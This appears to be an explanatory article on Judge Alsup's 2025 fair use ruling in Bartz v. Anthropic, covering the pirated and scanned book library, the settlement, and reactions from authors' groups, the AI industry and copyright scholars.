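# Reactions to Judge William Alsup's fair use ruling in Bartz v. Anthropic

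## What the order of 23 June 2025 decided

*Bartz v. Anthropic* is a copyright lawsuit that three authors brought in August 2024 against Anthropic, the company behind the AI service Claude. Anthropic had copied their books without permission and used them to train large language models, which learn statistical patterns from huge amounts of text and use them to write new text. On 23 June 2025 Judge William Alsup, of the federal trial court in San Francisco, held that training the models was fair use, the US copyright defence that permits some copying without permission. But he held that fair use did not excuse downloading millions of pirated books to build a permanent library. The piracy holding led to a $1.5 billion settlement, which the court approved in July 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright Law*, a legal briefing for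 the US Congress. Authors' groups, AI companies and copyright scholars still disagree about which holding matters more and whether the reasoning is sound.

### The books

Andrea Bartz writes novels, and Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson write non-fiction. Nine of their books are at issue, and the facts about them come mostly from the ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025).

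Anthropic could have bought books from the start, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to avoid what he called a "legal/practice/business slog". In early 2021 a co-founder, Ben Mann, downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 books that he knew to be pirated. In June 2021 he took at least five million more copies from Library Genesis, or LibGen, and in July 2022 the company took at least two million from the Pirate Library Mirror. All three are shadow libraries, which distribute books without permission. Alsup recounted in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Class Certification* (2025), a month after the fair use ruling, that engineers compared catalogues before the last download and took only what they had not already got from LibGen. The total of over seven million copies includes duplicates, such as five copies of Graeber's *The Good Nurse*.

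Anthropic later became less keen on training with pirated books "for legal reasons", but it kept the files. In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project. Turvey sent an email or two to major publishers about licences, let the conversations lapse, and began buying print books in bulk instead, many of them second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. Anthropic spent many millions of dollars on millions of books this way, including all nine of the plaintiffs' titles.

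Anthropic put all the books, pirated or bought, into one permanent digital store, the central library. Engineers then picked subsets of it to train particular models. They made a working copy of each chosen book, removed page numbers and the like, turned the text into sequences of numbers, and copied the result repeatedly during training. The authors contended that each finished model also held a compressed, nearly verbatim copy of the books. People tend to forget that Alsup assumed this was true when he approved the training.

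### One use or several?

Fair use comes from Section 107 of the Copyright Act, where Congress listed four factors for courts to weigh:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial
2. the nature of the copyrighted work (a novel gets more protection than a table of facts)
3. how much of the work the copier took
4. the effect on the market for the work, or on its value

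A use is "transformative" if its purpose or character differs from that of the original, and this helps the copier on the first factor. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has described the fourth factor as the most important. Anthropic had to prove that its use was fair.

A judge has to decide what "the use" is before weighing whether it is fair, and much of this case depended on that decision. Anthropic said it had copied the books for one purpose, training, and that this purpose should justify every copy it made in the process. The authors said Anthropic had used the books in at least two ways, first to build a library and then to train models on parts of it.

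Alsup agreed with the authors. He relied on *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*, a 2023 Supreme Court decision that requires courts to judge each use separately, and by what the copier did with the work rather than what it intended. Anthropic kept pirated books even after deciding never to train on them again. Its staff planned to "store everything forever" and built search tools so that engineers could find books for other purposes. Some of the pirated books were never used for training. Alsup also drew on *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco*, a 1990s case about an oil company whose researchers photocopied journal articles. In that case, the company had paid for the articles in its central library, the copies in researchers' personal desk collections infringed, and copies for use in the laboratory might have been fair.

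Anthropic later complained that the judge had invented the split. In August, Alsup replied in his *Order Denying Motion to Stay* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) that the authors had argued all along that the downloading was an infringement in its own right. He added that Anthropic's own brief had described collecting the books as a step before training.

Judge Alsup distinguished three kinds of copies: those used for training, the scans that replaced print books Anthropic had bought (the format change), and the pirated copies in Anthropic's library.

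| Factor | Training copies | Format change | Pirated library copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and character | Favours Anthropic | Favours Anthropic | Favours authors |
| Nature of the work | Favours authors | Favours authors, slightly | Favours authors |
| Amount taken | Favours Anthropic | Favours Anthropic | Favours authors |
| Market effect | Favours Anthropic | Neutral | Favours authors |
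| Result | Fair use | Fair use | Not fair use; trial ordered |

*District Court Issues AI Fair Use Decision* (2025), a client note from the law firm Goodwin, lists the same results in a grid. The U.S. Copyright Office's summary, *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, also gives these results and classifies the outcome as "Mixed Result".

### Why the training was fair

Alsup called the purpose of the training "transformative — spectacularly so". His main argument in the fair use order was a comparison with human readers, which the authors had introduced. They argued that training a model on their books was like using the books to teach a person to read and write, so they should be able to refuse. Alsup drew the opposite conclusion. People may have to pay to get hold of a book, he wrote, but making them pay again each time they reread it, remember it or draw on it in their own writing would be "unthinkable".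 He also wrote that someone who memorised the modern classics and then wrote in a blend of their styles would break no law.

As a fallback, the authors argued that computers should not be allowed to do what people do. They cited a decision from earlier in 2025 against Ross Intelligence, a company that had trained a legal search tool on material from its rival Westlaw. Alsup replied that Ross's tool did the same job as Westlaw and wrote nothing new. According to the Congressional Research Service, the appeals court that ruled against Ross in September 2026 also pointed out that Ross's AI was not generative.

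The authors never alleged that Claude had given anyone an infringing copy of their books. Anthropic had placed filtering software between the model and its users, and Alsup found no output in the record that users could trace to the authors' works. He returned to this point under the first, third and fourth fair use factors, and wrote that if users had received infringing outputs, "this would be a different case". Much of his ruling on training depends on the absence of that allegation. Authors who can show infringing outputs are free to sue over them.

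Alsup agreed that the authors had a point about the amount taken. Anthropic had copied whole books, and it did not strictly need theirs, since it could have used other books or hired writers to produce examples of good prose. But the test is whether the copying was reasonably necessary. Training a model takes billions of words, so Anthropic needed at least hundreds of thousands of books, and copying any one of them was about as reasonable as copying any other.

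The remaining issue was harm to the market, on which the authors made two arguments. They first said that AI would lead to an explosion of works competing with theirs, an idea now known as market dilution. Alsup assumed that it would, but held that such competition did not count. He wrote that their complaint was no different from objecting that "training schoolchildren to write well" would produce too many competitors. The authors also said that Anthropic had deprived them of a market for licensing their books for AI training. Alsup accepted that such a market could develop, but found that it was "not one the Copyright Act entitles Authors to exploit". Both answers are conclusions of law, so better evidence of lost sales or lost licences would not have changed them. This is partly why other judges and scholars have criticised them so strongly.

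Alsup ruled that scanning the purchased books was fair use on much narrower grounds. He declined Anthropic's request to excuse it as part of training. He accepted it because each scan replaced a paper copy that Anthropic had paid for and then destroyed. The scan saved space and made the text searchable, and nobody outside the company received it. He assumed that the authors had lost some digital sales to the scanning, but found that copyright gave them no right to charge again for a change of format.

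### Why the pirated library was not

That reasoning did not apply to the books Anthropic took from shadow libraries, because it had paid nothing for them and had no paper copies to replace. Alsup wrote that the pirated copies "plainly displaced demand for Authors' books — copy for copy". Anthropic had acquired them to build a general library, and he did not consider that use transformative. A purchased library would have served the same purpose, as the company showed when it later bought one.

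Anthropic argued that Claude does not compete with the books, that one lost sale is too small to matter, and that it could have borrowed the books or bought them used without paying the authors anything. Alsup replied to the last point that Anthropic had not done so. On the second, he said that a court must ask what would happen if everybody behaved this way. He answered that question by quoting Anthropic's own lawyer, who had told him at the hearing that you "can't just bless yourself by saying I have a research purpose" and then take any textbook you like, because that would destroy academic publishing.

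### Does the training ruling cover pirated books?

Many accounts say the order's approval of training does not cover pirated books. Publishers Weekly, the book trade magazine, reported that Alsup had approved training on "legally acquired" books. Bruni (2026), in the law journal article *Training on Trial*, says the same of this ruling and of *Kadrey v. Meta*, which another judge in the same court decided two days later. She adds that Alsup found that using pirated works in training was infringing.

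Judge Alsup did not limit his fair use ruling on training to purchased books. He concluded in his summary that "the use of the books at issue to train Claude and its precursors" was fair. He had already explained that those books came from "pirated and purchased sources", and subsets of all three shadow library collections had gone into training. The formal ruling "grants summary judgment for Anthropic that the training use was a fair use", with no exception for where a copy came from. The ruling in *Kadrey* was not limited to purchased books either, since Meta's training books also came from shadow libraries.

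The pirated books also mattered to the training. Anthropic's models took a "performance hit" when it stopped using them, according to internal documents that Alsup cited in the class certification order. But in the August order, Alsup complained that Anthropic still refused to tell him how many of the seven million copies it had used, and wrote that "for all we know, most were never used".

The misreading is understandable, because Alsup did say something close to it. He doubted that "any accused infringer could ever meet its burden" of showing that it needed to take a book from a pirate site when it could have bought one. Such piracy, he wrote, is "inherently, irredeemably infringing", even if the copier immediately puts the copies to a transformative use and then discards them. His next paragraph, however, begins, "But this order need not decide this case on that rule." Anthropic had kept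 its copies for a library, and that was enough for him to rule against it. Lawyers call remarks like his about piracy dicta, meaning that the outcome does not depend on them and other courts need not follow them. The Congressional Research Service treats them as dicta and describes the training ruling as covering both bought and pirated books. Even the Authors Guild, which condemned the ruling, told Publishers Weekly that it covered "pirated or scanned books".

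Goodwin takes a more careful version of the opposite view, that Alsup never ruled on whether training with pirated works is fair. Alsup did approve the training copies Anthropic made from its pirated library, so Goodwin is wrong about those. Goodwin is right about a company that downloads a pirated book purely to train on it and then deletes it. Alsup left that case undecided, though he strongly hinted that the company would lose.

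So Anthropic can be liable for one copy of a book but not another. It downloaded Bartz's novel *The Lost Night* from all three shadow libraries. If it trained a model on one of those files, the training copy was fair use and Bartz has no claim over it, but she still has a claim over the downloads. Alsup said in July that Anthropic was liable for pirated copies "regardless of whether they were used for training". Buying the book later did not remove that liability, though it might lower the damages.

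### What Alsup left open

Only Anthropic had asked for summary judgment, which is a ruling without trial on issues where the material facts are not in dispute. Alsup granted it for the training copies and the format change but refused it for the pirated library. The refusal did not mean that the authors had won that part, so "liable" was too strong a word. Alsup noted that if the authors had asked for judgment themselves, he would have had to read the evidence in Anthropic's favour.

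Alsup himself was inconsistent about whether liability was settled. In June he ordered a trial on the pirated copies "and the resulting damages", as if only the amount remained to be decided. The sentence about liability followed in July. Then in the August order he wrote that Anthropic would have "every opportunity to perfect its affirmative defense at trial", with the jury finding the facts and the judge using them to decide fair use. Of these, the August version fits the procedure. Still, Anthropic must have thought its chances were poor, because the judge had already found all four factors against it.

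Alsup also made no ruling on copies that engineers took from the library for purposes other than training. Hundreds of engineers had access to the library, and some made such copies, but Anthropic had "dodged discovery" on the point and the record held too little evidence for him to decide. The trial was due to start on 1 December 2025, but the case settled before then.

A trial was so dangerous because of statutory damages, which a copyright owner can choose instead of proving an actual loss. Under the Ninth Circuit's *17.37 Copyright—Damages—Statutory Damages (17 U.S.C. § 504(c))*, a model jury instruction from the federal appeals court that covers California, a jury awards between $750 and $30,000 for each work. It can go up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, and down to $200 if it was innocent. Anthropic's bad faith, which Alsup had set aside when deciding fair use, would have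 counted when the jury set the amount.

Statutory damages are awarded per work, so three pirated copies of *The Lost Night* count as one. They are available only for books whose owners registered the copyright before the infringement began or within three months of publication. Anthropic's lawyers, arguing against a class action, based their damages estimate on five million distinct works. At the ordinary minimum of $750 per work, that comes to $3.75 billion, minus the amount for any books not registered in time.

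## First statements from authors' groups and the AI industry

Alsup filed his order late on Monday, 23 June 2025, and Anthropic responded the next day. The company said it was "pleased" that he had found the training "transformative — spectacularly so". Most of the rest of its statement quoted him again, on models that "turn a hard corner and create something different". O'Brien (2025) pointed out in the Associated Press article *Anthropic’s landmark copyright ruling is a victory for the AI industry* that Anthropic did not address the piracy claims.

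Michigan Public's *In a first-of-its-kind decision*, a report from later that week by the US public radio network NPR, includes a longer statement in which Anthropic objected to the trial. "We believe it's clear that we acquired books for one purpose only," the company said, adding that the court had found that purpose fair. Alsup had just rejected this single-use argument. By 2 July Anthropic was "evaluating all options", according to Campus Technology's *Federal Court Rules AI Training with Copyrighted Books Fair Use* (2025).

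The plaintiffs' lawyers declined to comment to the Associated Press and NPR, and the plaintiffs did not respond to a request for comment from CBS News. So the public case for authors came from organisations that were not parties to the lawsuit.

### Why the Authors Guild was both angry and pleased

In *Mixed Decision in Anthropic AI Case*, the Authors Guild, a professional association for writers, said it was "relieved" that Alsup had recognised Anthropic's "massive, criminal-level, unexcused ebook piracy". It disagreed with his finding that training was fair use, complained that he had rushed, and had "no doubt" that an appeals court would reverse him. The case settled before an appeals court ruled on the issue.

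The guild's chief executive, Mary Rasenberger, sounded much more positive. "The impact of this decision for book authors is actually quite good," she told NPR. She said that Alsup had understood the piracy, and that deliberate piracy brings statutory damages that are "quite high per book".

The two positions are compatible because a copyright owner gets only one such award per work. An author whose novel was in the pirated library, and who had registered her copyright in time, could claim an award for the download. If Alsup had also ruled against the training, she would still have had only one award for that novel, although a jury might have set it higher. Losing the argument about training therefore cost her little money in this case.

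The ruling gave other authors none of what they had hoped for. The plaintiffs had asked to represent two groups, one of which consisted of authors whose books Anthropic had bought, scanned and used for training. Alsup ruled that both the scanning and the training were fair use, which left that group with nothing to sue over. If other judges follow him, authors whose books other developers buy in future will be in the same position. The guild was objecting to the rule and Rasenberger was talking about the money, so their positions are consistent.

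Her optimism depended on class certification, which would allow the three authors to sue on behalf of everyone in their position. Alsup had not yet ruled on it in June. The order lists only six of the three authors' own titles among the pirated books. Even at the maximum of $150,000 each, damages would come to $900,000, a small sum for Anthropic, which had over a billion dollars in annual revenue. The potential damages became a serious threat to the company when Alsup certified the class in July.

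The guild also expected the scale of the piracy to persuade courts to tell developers that they "must license" books. But Alsup had just approved a cheaper alternative to licensing, which was to buy print copies and scan them. These copies were often second-hand, and authors earn nothing from the sale of used books.

### A "mixed bag" for copyright owners

Keith Kupferschmid, head of the Copyright Alliance, an advocacy group for copyright owners, called the decision "a mixed bag" in Law360's *Anthropic Copyright Ruling May Spur More AI Licensing Deals* (2025). He thought that on training, Alsup should have asked whether Claude's output served the same purpose as the books, not whether it resembled them. He liked the piracy ruling because, he said, most AI companies were taking material from pirate sites, which gave the decision "a very wide reach".

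The Copyright Alliance's *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message* disagreed with the many commentators who were calling the ruling a big win for AI companies, and said the piracy holding could prove to be the most important part. It also overstated that holding. According to the alliance, taking training material from shadow libraries is "unequivocally not fair use", even for a developer that deletes the files immediately. It quoted Alsup's remark to that effect without mentioning that it was dicta. Because it was, a developer that kept no library could still argue the point before another judge.

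Some larger organisations commented on related events, not on this order. Meta's spokesperson praised fair use that week as "a vital legal framework", but Publishers Weekly's *Meta Wins AI Copyright Case but Judge Writes Roadmap for Authors Revenge* shows that he meant Meta's own victory in *Kadrey*. In August, the technology trade association CCIA (2025) joined a court brief challenging the class certification. The Association of American Publishers later endorsed the settlement.

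### Those who called it a win for AI

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, was the most openly relieved. In his letter to readers, *A Major Risk to AI Development Just Decreased* (2025), he listed three things that could slow AI down: regulation that stifles innovation, loss of access to advanced chips, and rules that cut off training data. He thought the ruling had reduced the third risk. He wrote that his friends at companies that train large models spend much of their day finding and cleaning data, and that books are an important source. Ng admitted that Anthropic might still be liable for piracy and that other developers would probably have to re-examine their datasets. He also felt for writers who feared for their livelihoods, and he hoped somebody would find a fair way to compensate them.

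In *The first copyright ruling on generative AI training is a win*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2025) called the training half of the ruling "far more important", because no court had previously said that companies could train on copyrighted work without permission. He expected Anthropic to lose on piracy. Assuming hundreds of thousands of pirated works and the ordinary range of statutory damages, he estimated that this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and perhaps billions. The $1.5 billion settlement fell at the upper end of that estimate. Lee suggested that such a bill "could be a small price to pay" for a clear path to legal training. A competitor that had bought its books would be in an even better position, since it could follow the same path without paying piracy damages.

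Mike Masnick of the technology policy blog Techdirt wrote in *Judge Alsup* (2025) that the decision might cost Anthropic "some serious money" but was "great news" for generative AI if it survived.

The libertarian magazine Reason went furthest, presenting the ruling in *Federal Judge Recognizes the Right To Train AI on Copyrighted Works* as a victory for everyone who uses language models, while accepting that Anthropic's use of pirated books was illegal. It predicted that AI tools would become more expensive if an appeals court reversed Alsup, but gave no figures. It also reported his finding that training "did not and will not displace demand" for the authors' books, but omitted his qualification, "or not in the way that counts under the Copyright Act", which allows for the flood of competing books that he had assumed.

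Ng and Reason both celebrated the ruling but underestimated how much it gave AI companies. They thought Alsup had approved training only on legally acquired books. The Authors Guild, which strongly objected to that approval, correctly described it as covering books "however obtained".

### How narrow was the win?

Eryk Salvaggio, who researches AI and the humanities at Cambridge, based an argument on the same mistake. *In Copyright ‘Wins’ for Anthropic and Meta, Judges Leave Ample Room* (Salvaggio, 2025) calls the ruling "a very narrow win" because "it applies only to books that Anthropic bought and digitized". In his view, the purchase gave Anthropic the right to train.

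The order does not support this, since its approval of training covers pirated books too. Alsup's footnotes mention at least eight portions of the LibGen and Pirate Library Mirror collections that Anthropic had trained on, compared with at least three sets of scanned books. (These are counts of datasets, so they don't tell us how many books were in each.)

Salvaggio made two mistakes. He treated it as crucial that Anthropic eventually bought a copy of every title the plaintiffs were suing over. He also quoted Alsup's reason for allowing the format change, which Alsup had kept separate from his reasons for allowing the training.

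Other readers got this right within days. In *Anthropic and Meta Decisions on Fair Use* (2025), the law firm Debevoise wrote that both judges had found training fair "even when those works were obtained from unauthorized piracy websites". Public Knowledge, which campaigns for open access to information, gives the same reading in *Courts Agree*.

Still, Debevoise also called the rulings "narrow and fact-specific". Salvaggio led with a weaker argument for narrowness, but he also noticed how much depended on the absence of infringing output from Claude. A developer whose chatbot recites long passages from novels could not expect the same result, even if it had bought every book.

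Salvaggio's version is adequate as practical advice, since a developer that buys its books avoids the liability Anthropic faced. The error matters more to authors, who could have made a claim over the models as well as the library if training on pirated books had itself been infringing.

### What they were disagreeing about

Much of the argument that week came from people answering different questions, which Masnick separated better than most. In a second post, Techdirt's *Two Judges, Same District, Opposite Conclusions* (2025), he called Alsup's ruling "probably a win for AI innovation but a loss for Anthropic". He thought *Kadrey* was the reverse, a clear win for Meta that could be devastating for everyone else, because the judge in that case believed training would usually be illegal.

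Reason called the case a win for Anthropic and Masnick called it a loss, but they disagreed less than the headlines suggest. Both accepted that the company had broken the law or probably had. Masnick was closer to right, judging by what Anthropic ended up paying.

Kupferschmid and Ng wanted very different things from copyright law, but both expected the piracy ruling to cause trouble for companies that had used shadow libraries. Commentators disagreed about what should replace the pirated books. Lee saw a "blueprint" for training without permission, while Matt Braunel, a lawyer who spoke to Law360, thought developers with licences would run a much lower risk. Braunel's caution was reasonable, because other judges do not have to follow a trial court's decision, and Ng, Lee and Masnick had all made their views conditional on the ruling surviving an appeal.

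The deepest disagreement was over what the law should be. The Authors Guild wanted developers to pay for licences. The digital rights group EFF called Alsup's reasoning on training "spot on" and did not discuss the pirated library. Public Knowledge also supported the training ruling, arguing that a licensing requirement would hand control of AI to media conglomerates and Big Tech. But it said few developers could take the lawful route Alsup had approved, which meant spending millions of dollars on books. It wanted publicly accessible collections of lawfully acquired works, so that smaller developers and researchers could train models too.

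## The dispute among scholars and judges over the training ruling

James Grimmelmann, a professor at Cornell's law and technology schools, expected other judges to find Alsup's approach useful. He told Law360 that it offered "a roadmap" for judges who favour AI innovation but don't want to give developers "a blank check to do whatever they want". He said developers could also follow it and keep training, with some limits on how they did it.

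Edward Lee, a law professor at Santa Clara University (not the journalist Timothy B. Lee), called the decision "Solomonic" on his blog, ChatGPT Is Eating the World, because each side had won half. He agreed with "all or nearly all" of the training half but objected to Alsup's suggestion that a pirated source might rule out fair use. He argued that every fair use defence involves copying without permission, so courts would have to explain how a "pirated" copy differs from a merely unauthorised one. Search engines, for example, copy websites without asking, and few people call that piracy. Lee feared that a broad enough rule against pirated sources would become a duty to buy licences and leave no room for fair use.

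Matthew Sag of Emory University argued in the title of a post that Anthropic's multi-billion dollar loss "is really a win (for AI)". Authors Alliance, a non-profit that represents authors who want their work widely shared, recommended Sag's post in its commentary *Bartz v. Anthropic*.

Other scholars were more critical. Bruni, a copyright lawyer and independent scholar, argued in the *Journal of the Copyright Society* in 2026 that training differs from human reading and that both Alsup and the judge in *Kadrey v. Meta* had dismissed licensing too quickly. She also argued that developers cause a harm she calls "value extraction" when they take value from the way authors write without contributing to the incentives that got the books written, even if no reader buys an AI-written book instead. The statute gives this idea some support, since the fourth factor mentions the "value" of a work as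 well as its market. But a parody or a book review also takes something of value without paying, so a court would need a way to distinguish training from those uses.

### What Warhol requires

Alsup used the Supreme Court's *Warhol* decision to treat the library and the training as separate uses, but his critics say he then ignored the rest of the decision. In *Warhol*, the Andy Warhol Foundation had licensed to a magazine a portrait of the musician Prince that Warhol had made from a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. Both pictures were used to illustrate magazine stories about Prince, and the foundation lost.

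The Authors Guild reads *Warhol* to mean that transformation is a matter of degree, which judges must weigh against the commercial nature of the use and the other factors. It complained that Alsup found the training transformative with little explanation and then let that finding settle the rest of the analysis. The Copyright Alliance accused him of "complete disregard" for the fact that Claude is a commercial product. It also argued that a use with the same ultimate purpose as the original cannot be transformative, even if no output infringes.

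Alsup answered that the purpose was different because Anthropic had used the books to build something that writes new text. Three technology trade groups, CCIA, AI Progress and NetChoice, defended that view in their April 2026 *Brief of the Computer and Communications Industry Association*. They filed it in *Concord v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit by music publishers over song lyrics that Anthropic used to train Claude. The groups argue that Warhol's portrait was not fair use because the foundation licensed it for exactly the same purpose as the photograph. They also cite *Google v. Oracle*, in which the Supreme Court in 2021 approved Google's commercial copying of software code because Google had used it to build a new platform.

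The complaint about profit is the weaker of the two. Judge Vince Chhabria, who decided *Kadrey*, considered Meta's commercial motive and still found its training "highly transformative". Even if Alsup said too little about Anthropic's revenue, saying more would probably not have changed his ruling.

The complaint about purpose is harder to answer because the answer depends on which purpose a court considers. The trade groups focus on training, in which a computer analyses statistical relationships between pieces of text, while the Copyright Alliance focuses on what people do with the finished model, which includes writing books. Bruni points out that *Warhol* requires judges to examine the specific use, but one model has countless uses. It can translate a letter, help someone practise Spanish or imitate a novelist. Earlier technologies were more predictable. A search of Google's scanned books,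 for example, always gives the same kind of result.

The trade groups also call training "non-expressive", meaning that the developer wants patterns in the text, not the author's expression. Bruni cites the copyright scholar Daniel Gervais, who argues that developers copy these works for the quality of their expression. Chhabria took a similar view, reasoning that Google's book search would work just as well on gibberish, while Meta's model Llama needed good writing to learn from. He found the training transformative anyway, so developers can lose this argument and still win on the first factor.

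### Schoolchildren and market dilution

A five-sentence passage in Alsup's order attracted the most criticism. In it, he assumed that training would produce a flood of competing works, such as other summaries of the same events and other compelling fiction, but wrote that the authors might as well complain that "training schoolchildren to write well would result in an explosion of competing works". He added that copyright law is not concerned with that kind of displacement and that the Copyright Act "seeks to advance original works of authorship, not to protect authors against competition".

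The Copyright Alliance called Alsup's comparison of AI training to teaching children to write "absurd", given the speed and scale at which AI can write, and complained that he had spent only one page on training's effect on the market. Two days after the order, Chhabria made the same criticism in his *Kadrey* ruling. He wrote that teaching children to write is "not remotely like" creating a product that lets one person generate "countless competing works with a miniscule fraction of the time and creativity", and that this "inapt analogy" was no excuse for "blowing off the most important factor".

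Both sides can use the comparison with human readers. In *Kadrey*, law professors who backed the authors argued that a model learns from a book much as a person does, so Meta was using the books for their ordinary purpose and its use was not transformative. Chhabria also rejected that argument, reasoning that a model does not read the way people do.

Chhabria then set out the theory of market dilution, which holds that people can use a model trained on books to produce huge numbers of new ones. Even if the new books copy no sentences from existing ones, together they can take sales from them or make them harder to find in online shops. He expected the damage to be uneven, writing that Agatha Christie's sales would probably survive but the next Agatha Christie might never get noticed. In his view, such harm could defeat a fair use defence even when the use was highly transformative.

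Meta still won. The authors had not mentioned dilution in their complaint or their own motion, and Chhabria found that they had offered only speculation. He said future plaintiffs should answer whether the defendant's model can write such books, whether those books compete with the plaintiffs' own, how many sales they take, and how much greater that loss is than it would be if developers could not copy the plaintiffs' books.

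| Claimed harm | Alsup in *Bartz* | Chhabria in *Kadrey* |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives users copies of the books | The authors did not allege it | Tests got no more than 50 words and punctuation marks out of Llama |
| Lost fees for training licences | Authors have no right to this market | Rejected as circular |
| A flood of competing books | Assumed, but does not count | Could count, but the authors had too little evidence |

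Alsup rejected dilution as a matter of law. Bruni writes that he rejected it as too speculative, but that description fits how Chhabria treated the evidence in *Kadrey*. An author with good evidence that she lost sales to non-infringing AI books could therefore win before Chhabria but not before Alsup.

Authors Alliance's *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now* replied that no earlier case had let speculative market disruption alone defeat a transformative use. Chhabria himself acknowledged that the theory was new. The group also doubted that anyone could prove it, because so many things affect a book's sales that isolating the effect of one company's model would be almost impossible. In its post on *Bartz*, Authors Alliance added that the market is already saturated. Publishers bring out about 2.2 million books a year, and someone who read one every day for fifty years would finish fewer than 20,000.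 This shows that authors already face enormous competition, but not that more would be harmless.

The trade groups' brief in *Concord* makes a better argument. Suppose an author has written a children's book about a trip to the zoo, and AI users start producing popular zoo books. The author faces the same competition whether or not a developer trained on her book. If an author whose work nobody copied suffers the same loss, the loss seems to come from competition, which copyright permits.

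Bruni notes, in a point that could be used in reply, that under the statute courts consider the effect of the "use", and that training begins with exact copies of whole books, which a human writer absorbing a style does not make. She also describes a study in which Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon asked both AI models and writers with graduate training to imitate well-known authors in short passages. Expert and lay readers judged the passages without knowing who or what had written them. When the models were only prompted, the experts strongly preferred the human writers' passages and lay readers were divided. After the researchers trained a model further on all of an author's books, both groups preferred the AI passages for style and overall quality.

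This suggests that copying a particular author's books can create a stronger competitor to that author, which the zoo example leaves out. But training on one author's complete works is very different from training a general model on millions of books. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and Chamber of Progress (2026), a digital rights group and a technology industry coalition, cite MIT research on images suggesting that any single example affects the output less as the training data grows. An author suing over a general model would therefore struggle with Chhabria's last question, because she would have to show what difference the copying made.

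Edward Lee objects to market dilution on constitutional grounds in a 2026 article that both Bruni and the trade groups cite. He argues that the theory would in effect give authors control over styles and genres, and so exceed Congress's constitutional power to protect authors' writings. He also thinks it would restrict speech by treating lawful new books as harmful because they resemble old ones. This second argument slightly overstates *Kadrey*, since Chhabria was asking whether the developer should have paid for the copies it trained on and did not propose to ban any AI-written book.

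### Who may sell training licences?

The Authors Guild was baffled by Alsup's statement that authors have no right to a market for training licences. It said that such a market already existed and that he had not explained how he could take it away from them. The Copyright Alliance added that a court can protect a market before it is mature, because the fourth fair use factor refers to a work's "potential market".

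Alsup and Chhabria both rejected the licensing argument because they thought it was circular. If a critic quotes a poem in a review without paying, the poet is owed a licence fee only if the quotation is not fair use, which is what the court is trying to decide. If every unpaid fee counted as harm, no fair use defence could succeed on the fourth factor.

Bruni thinks both judges' reasoning was also circular. They found training transformative, concluded that authors had no right to charge for it, and so found no harm to a licensing market, which made the fourth factor merely repeat the first. She prefers the established test from *Texaco*, under which courts count licensing markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". Alsup had relied on that photocopying case when he analyzed the library separately from the training.

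That test would make the state of the market important. In October 2026 the Copyright Alliance (2026) argued in a brief in the combined copyright lawsuits against OpenAI in New York that "robust" licensing markets exist. It cited deals such as those between the *New York Times* and Amazon, and between Universal Music and Stability AI. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and Chamber of Progress called the same kind of argument circular and impractical in a brief in *In re Mosaic*, where authors are suing the AI companies Databricks and MosaicML. Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages that many developers train on, holds more than 9.5 petabytes of data, and nobody could negotiate with all the owners.

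Books fall somewhere between these examples. They have identifiable owners, unlike much of the web, but Meta discovered that the right to license a book for training usually belonged to the author, not the publisher. According to the findings in *Kadrey* that Authors Alliance quotes, Meta discussed spending up to $100 million on licences, but only one publisher gave it a price. Meta abandoned its efforts after confirming that LibGen had most of the works that certain publishers could license. It is hard to know whether a market can develop when buyers can take the books for free, so Meta's difficulty in getting prices may not show that a licensing market is unworkable.

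The licensing argument has the best chance in the OpenAI litigation, because appeals from the New York judge go to the court that decided *Texaco*. It has had less success in California, where Judge Eumi Lee, who is hearing *Concord*, refused in March 2025 to accept that lost licensing opportunities had caused the music publishers irreparable harm. She wrote that they were asking her to "define the contours of a licensing market for AI training" before anyone had settled the fair use question, as Brittain (2025) reported for Reuters.

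### The scanning and the timing

The Authors Guild also objected to the ruling on the scanned books. It said that two decisions, *Capitol Records v. ReDigi* and *Hachette v. Internet Archive*, firmly establish that changing a work's format is not transformative. ReDigi, which ran a marketplace for second-hand music files, and the Internet Archive, which lent scans of printed books to the public, both lost their cases.

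Alsup had allowed Anthropic's scanning because each scan replaced a destroyed paper copy and stayed inside the company. The second reason distinguishes the scanning from *ReDigi* and *Hachette* better than the first. ReDigi lost even though its system deleted the seller's file when it made the buyer's. But ReDigi and the Internet Archive were both supplying works to people who might otherwise have bought them. In *Kadrey*, Chhabria similarly distinguished *Hachette* because the copies in that case were direct substitutes for the originals.

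The guild's commercial point holds despite this distinction. Authors license print, electronic and audio rights separately, so a company that buys a paperback and scans it gets a digital book without paying for one. Alsup had held that such lost sales did not count against fair use, but an appeals court could easily have disagreed.

Both groups also objected that Alsup ruled before the end of discovery, the stage when each side must hand over evidence. The guild was particularly concerned about the missing evidence of harm to authors. But Authors Alliance pointed out that a judge deciding a defendant's request for summary judgment must read disputed facts in the plaintiffs' favour, and Alsup said he would hold gaps in the record against Anthropic. He had also assumed that competing books would flood the market and that a licensing market could develop.

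Whether the early ruling harmed the authors depends on which judge was right about the law on market harm. If Alsup was right, it did them little harm, but if Chhabria was right, they lost the chance to gather the kind of evidence that the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* lost because they lacked.

### The argument in court in 2026

Lawyers on both sides took these arguments into other cases. The first to reach an appeals court was between Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, and ROSS Intelligence. Practice Source's *ROSS is Boss Says Amicus Filing* describes a brief in which Edward Lee, Sag, Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Sprigman and Rebecca Tushnet called the trial judge's ruling against ROSS "unsound". They noted that he ruled before the judges in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* both found training highly transformative.

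Thomson Reuters had academic support too. LawNext's *Film Studios, News Media and Even Competitor LexisNexis* (2025) counted twelve outside briefs supporting the company, some from individual copyright professors, and ten supporting ROSS. The AI Coalition for Data Integrity, filing with the Writers Guild of America West and others, argued that *Kadrey* and *Bartz* had misapplied *Warhol*.

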